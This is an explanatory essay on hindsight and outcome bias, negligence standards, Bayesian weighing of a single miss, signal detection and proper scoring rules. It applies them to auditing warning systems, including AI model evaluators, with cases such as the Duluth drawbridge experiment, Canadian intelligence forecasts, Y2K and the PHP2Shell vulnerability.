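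Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect. In a second experiment, 80 students read the passages with an ending and were told to answer as they would have done without knowing it. The instruction barely helped, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher on average than the Before groups had. In a third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated by 8.7 points how highly others would rate it without knowing it.

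People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So an analyst who honestly says "I always thought this was likely" may be wrong.

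### Replications and the size of the effect

Replications have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment very closely with 890 people and found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome.

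Psychologists often report such effects as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Chen's team found an average *d* of 0.60, a medium-sized effect. Seda's team pooled all their comparisons and got 0.12, which is close to zero. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. However, the second failure, by Pinto in 2024, concerns depressive symptoms, as Seda's study does, and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent.

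Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a steadier estimate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. The two estimates are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the two groups are the same size.

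If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than one who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The average bias is therefore modest, and many people will not show it, but it can still change the verdict in a borderline case.

Hindsight bias also has separate parts, so someone can misremember a forecast and still feel surprised. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened.

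### Outcome bias

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions that differed only in who had made them and how they turned out. The students gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. The sample was very small, and each student saw both successes and failures, so some remembered an earlier answer and repeated it.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of these cases with 692 people. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant saw one version of the case, in which either the man or his physician decided to go ahead and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect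 and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient decided, it was 1.76 and 0.90. The effect sizes (*d*) were 1.10 and 0.77, much larger than the usual hindsight effect, though a single scenario may not be typical. Participants rated the same gamble lower when it failed, even though they knew the 8% risk in both versions and so had little reason to think the failure revealed a higher risk.

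Most of them said openly that one should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said that one definitely or probably should not, and even they rated successful decisions higher (1.71) than failed ones (0.96). An investigator's sincere promise to judge only the process is therefore weak protection against this bias. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt to reproduce an outcome bias in judgements of how ethical a decision was.

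### The drawbridge

Negligence law requires a jury to judge the defendant by what a reasonable person would have known before the accident, even though the jury hears the case only because the accident happened. Fischhoff's students found it hard to set aside a known outcome in this way. American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due when B < P × L, where B is the burden or cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

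Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment with 76 Stanford students on the formula. They adapted a real accident, described in Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. On a January night in 1959, two ships broke loose on the Buffalo River and hit a bridge that nobody had raised in time. The ships and ice dammed the river, which flooded for miles.

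In the students' version, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to hire an operator in winter, when no ships pass. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge to prevent a flood, which would do about $1,000,000 of damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood in any year is above 10%, because the expected damage would then exceed the operator's cost.

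All the students heard about half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, but never as high as the new bridge. A flood would also require ice, debris or a loose boat to jam under the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed that four or five had broken loose in forty years but could not say when.

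One group heard this as a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. A second group heard almost the same words as a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways things might have gone differently.

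| Group | What they decided | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting | The city should hire an operator | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | The city was negligent not to hire one | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | The city was negligent not to hire one | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Three quarters of the students who didn't know the outcome would have made the choice that 56.9% of those who knew it, across the two trial groups, called negligent. The judge's warning made no detectable difference. Because there were so few students, the gap between that 56.9% and the quarter who would have chosen differently without knowing the outcome is uncertain. A rough calculation from these figures puts it between about 11 and 54 percentage points.

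Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge other weaknesses. Unlike jurors, the students decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof. A trial may also invite people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability to match, since those who found against the city gave an average of 17.8%, hardly more than the 15.9% from those who wanted to hire the operator in advance. The planners may even have been the biased ones, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Judging the city in hindsight would still be unfair, because it had to decide in advance.

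Courts have judged human forecasters in a similar position. In October 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed about 300 people. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) think hindsight bias probably led the court to claim that the defendants should have known more than they did. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

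### Remedies with some support

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier studies reports that urging people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers have also failed.

Making people write down how things could have gone otherwise has worked better. In the more successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported each one. The judge in the drawbridge trial only asked the students to imagine alternatives, which may be why the instruction did not help. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write out the alternatives, but they did not test one. Even the better methods only reduce the bias, and Blank, Musch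 and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, warn that a sizable reduction usually takes great effort.

How one asks the question may also matter. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged the likelihood of an outcome first with hindsight, averaging 58.9%, and then from a foresight perspective, averaging 49.2%. The drop was about as large as the usual hindsight bias, so Fischhoff's finding that people cannot set the outcome aside does not hold in general. An inquiry could at least ask for the two estimates separately.

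Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work on outcome bias in which people relied less on the result after someone drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions. A reviewer might therefore read the reasons for a decision before reading about its outcome.

The surest remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who judge. Courts can seldom do this, because jurors can infer from the lawsuit that someone was harmed. An AI company can do it more easily. It can give outside reviewers ten old test reports, including one from the model that later caused harm, and ask them to grade each report without telling them which one that is. This works only if the harm has not already made the news.

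### When the outcome is evidence

Ignoring the outcome altogether would be a mistake. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that people are often right to change their minds about the earlier evidence once they know what happened. Outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people on the spot had. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the event suggests that some of the missing evidence pointed towards it. Outsiders may also have misread the evidence they do have, which the outcome can help reveal. Hedden imagines someone who cannot remember which of two statistical formulas is correct. One implies a 99.9% chance that a person exposed to a chemical will get a rare cancer, and the other implies a 0.1% chance. If the person gets cancer, the first formula is probably correct.

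Fischhoff accepted from the start that raising an estimate after seeing an outcome can be simply learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance of blue on the draw after that should be higher, about 57% if every mix was equally likely to begin with.

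Hedden admits that people can raise their estimates too far. Fischhoff's second experiment partly tests whether they do, because students' estimates could be checked against the answers of students who did not know the ending. In the four cases where the reported ending was true, students who were trying to ignore it overestimated those answers by 0.4, 13.3, 18.4 and 9.0 points. This looks more like overshooting than good inference, though there were only four cases and replications of the experiment disagree.

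In the drawbridge case, a juror can also learn correctly from the flood and still judge the city wrongly. Suppose the juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the yearly flood risk is 5% and a 30% chance that it is 15%. The average is 8%, so the city should not hire the operator. Then the bridge floods in its first winter. A flood is three times as likely at a 15% risk as at a 5% risk, so the juror should raise the probability of the 15% risk from 30% to 56%, which raises the average to 10.6%. The city should now hire an operator for next winter, but it was still right not to hire one for the first winter, because the flood had not yet happened.

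In the legal essay *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) draws the line between facts and standards. An outcome can help to establish the facts, including what a witness saw or knew. In one American case, a police officer shot a driver and said the driver had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed, but most of the judges held that the jury should not hear this because the officer had not known it. The dissenters replied that it was relevant to how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin's approach supports the dissenters' view that such evidence is relevant, though a judge may still exclude it if it would mislead a jury.

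An outcome cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. Everyone knows he has a 52.6% chance of losing, so whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. If a laboratory and its critics agree that a release carried a 2% risk of serious harm, any harm that follows cannot show that 2% was too much, though it can count against the claim that the risk was 2%.

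### What one miss proves

A miss counts more strongly against a warning system the more likely a poor system is than a good one to miss the same event. Suppose that a good system misses 20% of harmful events and a poor one misses 60%, and that before the event an investigator thinks the system is equally likely to be good or poor. If 100 systems of each kind faced the event, 20 good ones and 60 poor ones would miss it. Of the 80 systems that missed, 60 are poor, so a miss raises the probability that the investigated system is poor from 50% to 75%.

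The same calculation is quicker to extend to more events when done in odds. The odds that the system is poor start at 1 to 1. Poor systems catch 40% of events and good ones 80%, so a miss multiplies the odds by 60/20, or 3, and a catch multiplies them by 40/80, or one half.

| What the investigator knows | Odds that the system is poor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One miss | 3 to 1 | 75% |
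| Two misses | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One miss and three catches | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| At least one miss in ten events, the rest of the record unknown | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |

One miss is substantial evidence against a system, and anyone who dismisses it as bad luck ignores that evidence. But a quarter of systems with one miss are good, and three recorded catches would more than outweigh the miss. The row for two misses holds only if the misses were independent. If a single blind spot caused both, the second adds much less evidence.

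The last row describes what often happens in practice. Over ten events, a good system has an 89% chance of missing at least one, and a poor system is almost certain to. If investigators open a case because of one miss and never ask about the other nine events, they learn almost nothing about whether the system is good or poor. Wittlin notes a similar problem in negligence cases, which all involve an injury, so the injury cannot distinguish one case from another. Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that happened creates a related problem called the forecaster's dilemma.

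How much a miss tells us also depends on the starting odds. If nine in ten evaluators are good, one miss raises the chance that this one is poor from 10% to 25%. The factor of 3 holds only for events that good systems usually catch. For an attack so novel that good systems would miss it 90% of the time and poor ones 95%, a miss raises the probability that the system is poor from 50% to 51%.

After one surprise, people judging an AI evaluator should become more suspicious of it only to the extent that a competent evaluator would have been less likely than an incompetent one to miss the same danger. They should then check the records before assigning blame. In the example of the invented laboratory whose model helped criminals shut down a chain of hospitals, the miss is strong evidence against the evaluator if the hacking tools were free online and other testers routinely tried models with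 them. It is weak evidence if the tools did not exist at the time of the tests, because almost any evaluator would have missed the danger.

Even then, 75% is not enough to dismiss the evaluator, but it is ample reason to audit its other tests and to stop relying on them alone for the next release while the audit runs. Those steps protect the public if the evaluator is poor, and do fairly little harm if it was unlucky.

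## How to score warnings over many cases

One miss is limited evidence about a warning system, so a fair auditor also looks at its other cases. Counting them takes care because severe harms are rare, and people who act on a good warning may prevent the harm that would have confirmed the warning.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The test will produce 9 hits, 1 miss and about 50 false alarms from the 990 safe models. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

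This test flags safe cases half as often as the invented monitor of model releases did, but this raises the share of alarms that are true only from one in twelve to about two in thirteen. For at least half the alarms to be true, the test could flag no more than 9 of the 990 safe models, or 0.9%. If dangerous models were rarer, at one in 10,000, the same test would raise about 555 false alarms for every dangerous model it caught.

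The test is still very useful. An alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to 15%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. A laboratory with enough staff to study 60 models closely could expect to find nine of the ten dangerous ones by following the alarms. If it picked 60 models at random, it would probably find one or none.

### Skill and willingness to warn

A team can reduce its misses by warning more often, without getting better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, separates this skill from how readily the team warns. The theory represents the strength of the suspicious evidence in each case as a number. Dangerous cases tend to have higher numbers than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The team picks a threshold and warns about every case above it.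 A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. To reduce both, the team needs better evidence or better analysis, so that the two groups overlap less.

If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width, the usual measure of skill is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. A test that flags 5% of safe models has its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above their average score. If it also catches 90% of dangerous models, the threshold is 1.282 standard deviations below the average for that group, and adding the two distances gives a *d′* of about 2.93. Psychologists use much the same measure for the size of hindsight effects.

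Three teams with exactly this skill could produce very different records on the same 1,000 models:

| Share of safe models the team flags | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |
| 5% | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| 20% | 9.8 | 198 | 5% |

An inquiry that counted only misses would pick the third team, and one that counted only false alarms would pick the first. The release monitor, however, is less skilful than these teams. Its *d′* is 2.56, because it raises twice as many false alarms as the middle team to catch the same nine harms.

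*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes how intelligence agencies respond when politicians berate them for their latest famous mistake. The easiest response is to avoid repeating it, so analysts warn more readily after a miss and less readily after a false alarm. This moves them to a different row of the table without making them better at telling real threats from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers think agencies can improve by keeping score and testing their methods, but that few know how close they are to the point where they can get more hits only by accepting more false alarms.

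### How likely a harm must be before someone acts

Choosing a row of the table means deciding how many false alarms a hit is worth. Forecasters use the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution is worth taking when p > C/L, where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would avoid. The rule is a rearrangement of Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

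If a month of extra safety work costs a company $1 million and would avoid a loss of $20 million, the company should act on any probability above 5%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. If it receives 100 warnings that each carry a 6% probability, acting on all of them costs $100 million and avoids about six losses, worth $120 million. The company is right to act every time, even though about 94 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. If half the warnings near the threshold came true, the warner would be failing to report many dangers that were worth a precaution.

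The next table shows the total cost of precautions and losses for each of the three teams, where one precaution costs one unit. For simplicity, we assume that precautions always work.

| Policy | Loss is 20 times the precaution | 100 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on alarms from the team that flags 1% | 72 | 291 | 1,388 |
| Act on alarms from the team that flags 5% | 79 | 159 | 559 |
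| Act on alarms from the team that flags 20% | 212 | 226 | 301 |
| Never act | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The team that flags 20% of safe models is worse than useless when the loss is 20 times the burden of the precaution, but by far the best of the three teams when it is 500 times. Critics therefore can't fairly call a team alarmist or complacent until they have estimated how large the loss would have been. They should also count any trust that people lose after false alarms.

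People can disagree about the threshold because they bear different costs. If the company would pay only $5 million of the $20 million loss and the public would bear the rest, the company's threshold is 20%. It would ignore a warning of a 10% chance of the loss, even though the public would want it to act.

### Scoring probabilities

So far a warning has been either on or off. A forecaster who gives a probability provides more information, and an auditor can use all of it. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and what happened:

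Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The auditor averages the score over many forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The other common measure is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for this score too.

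Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is p but states r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

Other plausible scores lack this property. For example, an auditor might use the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would then expect a score of 0.32 by saying 20%, and a better score of 0.20 by saying 0%. If funders scored a forecasting body this way, it would do best by never mentioning a disaster it thought unlikely.

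The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, treat rare events very differently. If a disaster happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their average Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a forecaster who always says 1%. Their average logarithmic score is 25% worse. This makes the logarithmic score more useful when the size of a very small probability matters. But it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

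### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually examine forecasts after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. If people look only at the disasters that happened, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. A careful forecaster then has to choose between being accurate and looking good.

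In this invented example, three forecasters each judge the same 100 cases, 5 of which end in disaster. The first gives every case a 5% chance of disaster, and the second gives every case a 90% chance. The third tries to tell the cases apart, giving 40% to ten cases, four of which end in disaster, and 1% to the other ninety.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 5 disasters | Brier score on all 100 cases |
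|---|---|---|
| Always says 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Says 40% for ten cases and 1% for the rest | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The forecaster who always says 90% looks almost perfect if we score only the disasters. Over all the cases, this forecaster does far worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, because no disaster followed the other 95 forecasts.

The always-5% forecaster's score of 0.05 looks better than it is. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning they don't give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Anyone who knew the base rate could have got the same score. An auditor should therefore compare a warner's score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. The third forecaster's score is about 29% better than that baseline.

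Lerch and colleagues show that even an ideal forecaster can score worse than an alarmist when people count only the extreme outcomes. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome. The alarmist, called the "extremist," knew it too but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast, a very large error on this scale. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

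The effect disappears when events are highly predictable, because the ideal forecaster then predicts the extreme ones too. It is strongest when events are hard to predict, as wars and new technology usually are.

Someone who has to study only part of the record can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome, as Lerch and colleagues point out. An inquiry into a laboratory that rated a misuse "very unlikely" should collect every case the laboratory rated very unlikely and count how many went wrong. Collecting only the cases that went wrong, then checking what the laboratory had said about each, would recreate the dilemma.

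### Giving disasters more weight without rewarding alarmists

Auditors may reasonably care more about catastrophes than about minor mishaps. But multiplying the score by ten whenever a catastrophe happens makes the scoring rule improper. A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance would get the best expected score by stating about 34%, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34.

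Weighted scoring rules solve this by giving each question a fixed weight, whatever the answer turns out to be. Each year, a forecasting body might give the probability that AI-assisted cyberattacks will do more than $10 million of damage, more than $100 million and more than $1 billion. The auditor decides in advance that the billion-dollar question counts ten times as much, and scores it every year, including quiet years. Someone who always says 90% then loses ten times as many points on that question in each quiet year, so the weighting no longer rewards constant false alarms. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is a version that covers every possible level of damage at once.

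When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulation, with all the weight on the highest outcomes, the ideal forecaster again came first with 0.018, while the extremist scored 0.575. A third forecaster, who knew only the overall range of outcomes and nothing about the individual cases, scored 0.019. The score therefore makes it easy to identify an alarmist but hard to tell an expert from someone who knows only the base rate.

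Lerch and colleagues also found that in most of their tests the weighted rules were no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasters, and the plain logarithmic score was often the most sensitive. In response, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that the weighted rules help in one situation, when a forecaster is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere, such as a flood service that forecasts floods very well but drizzle badly.

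These remedies work only for forecasts that give probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that give only a single number, such as the expected height of a flood. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes splitting an ordinary score into parts for different ranges of outcome, and averaging each part over the same full set of events.

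### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Warning bodies seldom publish enough for anyone to score them. One of the best exceptions is a Canadian intelligence division that covered the Middle East and Africa for the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Its director, Alan Barnes, assigned a number to each probability word its analysts used, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The division left the numbers out of the reports that officials read but kept them on file, and Barnes began checking what happened afterwards.

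Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 of these forecasts, covering about six years. A typical one gave a 10% probability that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, described the results in the magazine Policy Options. In 94% of the forecasts, excluding the few at exactly 50%, the analysts had given more than 50% to something that happened or less than 50% to something that did not.

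The 94% could mean very little on its own, because if most of the events were unlikely, an analyst could get close to it by always saying "unlikely", just as a silent monitor can be right 99% of the time. Mandel and Barnes therefore also measured discrimination and calibration, and both were high. The main fault was underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought probable happened somewhat more often than they predicted, and the gap was widest on the hardest and most important questions. Mandel attributes this to pressure on analysts to avoid mistakes. An agency that knows about such a bias can correct for it, for instance by treating its analysts' 75% as a higher probability.

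Tetlock and Mellers praised the study of Canadian forecasts but asked how hard its questions were. A weather forecaster gets a better Brier score in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, than in St. Louis. Of the forecasts in the study, 59% covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. Over half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were certain or nearly certain, and right. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when hindsight could have affected their ratings, and nobody knows what they were comparing the questions with.

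Mandel and Barnes later extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They found no support for the objection that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. The authoritative key judgements, for example, were as accurate as the rest. But this doesn't show how the same analysts would do on questions five years ahead. The researchers could score only 2,013 of the forecasts, because the rest didn't use probability words that they could turn into numbers.

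Vaguely worded forecasts can still be scored to some extent. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed a method for scoring forecasts that contain no numbers and tried it on ten publicly available intelligence products. Events described in stronger language happened more often. Even so, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, which leaves them without a good answer to critics who judge them by their worst failure.

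### Short records and extreme events

A short record with no misses is weak evidence that a warning system is reliable. If a system has caught all ten harmful events it faced, the upper limit of its miss rate is still 26%, with 95% confidence, because a system with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring the limit down to 5%, the system would have to catch 59 harmful events in a row. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, testers would need to examine about 5,900 models to find 59 dangerous ones, and waiting for 59 real catastrophes instead would be unacceptable.

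Philip Tetlock and Nassim Taleb have argued over how far a track record can help with such events. Tetlock asks forecasters many questions with clear answers, scores every forecast, and studies who does well and why. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete in this way. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, they forecast hundreds of outcomes, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the lowest Brier score won. Tetlock and Mellers's group won with the help of volunteers. Because the organisers could randomly assign forecasters to different conditions, they could test whether training and teamwork improved accuracy, which an agency cannot do by reviewing only its disasters.

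Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan* (2007), objects that yes-or-no questions leave out what matters most, which is how much harm an event does. In 2013 he and Tetlock wrote a short paper on the difference between predicting an event and being exposed to its consequences. If the question is whether a pandemic will kill more than 10,000 people, the answer is "yes" whether it kills 20,000 or 20 million. In some fields, a single event can do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose that 99 events each do one unit of damage and the hundredth does 1,000. A forecaster who foresees the first 99 and misses the last is right 99% of the time but fails to foresee 91% of the damage.

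Tetlock and Mellers accept part of this, acknowledging that the Brier score penalizes underprediction and overprediction equally, although failing to predict a great disaster is usually worse. They joke that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect much praise.

The disagreement is about whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to extreme ones, and scores cannot easily settle it. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the truth is 1%, there is still a 60% chance that fifty years will pass without one and the forecaster will look right for a whole career. But a poor record on ordinary questions is a good reason to distrust someone on extreme ones. If events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance happen a third of the time, that forecaster's 0.1% estimates deserve little weight.

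Taleb advises relying less on prediction and limiting the damage from whatever happens. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will lose less in a cyberattack, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This advice is sound but incomplete, because the hospital still has to choose between paper records, spare generators and a flood wall, and it cannot choose sensibly without some idea of which disasters are likely. It also cannot decide based only on how large the possible loss is. If L is large enough, the cost-loss rule justifies acting on almost any warning, which leads to the worst-case analysis that Betts criticised.

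### Harms that warnings prevent

Every score so far treats the outcome as fixed, but people issue warnings in order to change outcomes. If the laboratory in the first example acts on every alarm and every precaution works, its nine hits become nine harmless releases, which count as false alarms. The record will then show about 59 false alarms, no hits and one miss, so the test looks worse the better people respond to its alarms.

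The Year 2000 problem is the standard example. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 little went wrong. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and pointed out that countries which had spent much less also had little trouble. Defenders answered that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers elsewhere had already made.

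Both may be partly right. Programmers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired system and watch it fail, so the fault was real. A few unrepaired systems did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But a real fault in one program does not show that power stations would have shut down, or that all the repair money was well spent.

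A similar argument broke out over PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers found bugs in it in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif worked out how to exploit them with help from AI, according to the journalist Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. The largest web hosts were to get the fixes before the foundation published them on 21 October, and many people expected a wave of break-ins within hours.

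*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said his agency had expected the attackers to move much faster.

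On 26 October there was still no widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher's decoy servers, set up to be easy targets, had recorded 35 successful break-ins. One security firm had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the embargo had largely held and that mass break-ins had mostly been averted. He credited this partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and warned that many servers still lacked the fix. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

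Calm after a warning is weaker evidence against it if people acted in the meantime. Suppose that before the fixes came out, an observer thought the danger was equally likely to be serious or slight. If it was serious, there was an 80% chance of mass break-ins without fixes and a 20% chance with them. If it was slight, there would be none either way. A quiet month should lower the observer's belief in a serious danger from 50% to 17% without fixes, but only to 44% with them, because even a serious danger would then usually have caused no mass break-ins.

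Someone also has to find out what happens where nobody acts on a warning. For *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the security researcher Pavur (2026) put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a server with the PHP flaw, turned off its firewall and invited anyone online to steal the money. Tens of thousands of people tried. One succeeded, using an attack he had built for that particular server, and one other got partway. So the danger was real, but most people with an AI model and a copy of the PHP code could not yet exploit the flaw. However, a single prize of $500 may not have attracted the most capable attackers, and the security firm Trail of Bits had reportedly built a much more reliable attack that it kept private.

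Comparing repaired servers with unrepaired ones provides a larger and more natural experiment. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* estimates how many servers run affected and repaired versions. If there were a million of each, and attackers broke into 20,000 of the unrepaired servers and none of the repaired ones, the fixes would have prevented roughly 20,000 break-ins. If attackers broke into almost none of either, the fixes would have prevented very few break-ins so far. But the two groups differ in other ways. Large hosts with valuable customers probably repaired their servers first, so the unrepaired servers may be less attractive to attackers, and their owners may be slower to notice a break-in.

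Unrepaired servers did not suffer mass attacks in the first days, which suggests that the difficulty of the attack protected them. It is harder to know what would have happened to the large hosts if they had not received fixes early. The prediction of immediate mass break-ins looks too confident, but the advice to repair servers at once was still good. Installing a fix usually costs much less than losing control of a server, so by the cost-loss rule even a modest probability of attack justified it. It is less clear whether Japanese banks should have taken services offline, because doing so cost much more.

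Forecasters can make disputes over whether precautions prevented a harm easier to settle by giving one probability for the harm if nobody acts and another if people take a named precaution. For example, a forecast might give a 40% chance of mass break-ins within two weeks if most servers remain unrepaired, and 5% if most have the fix. An auditor can score only the probability for the response people chose, but over many warnings some people will act and others will not. If those who ignored the warnings faced similar dangers to those who heeded them, yet came to harm no more often, the claim that precautions prevented the harm becomes hard to defend.

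## How to reconstruct what could have been known

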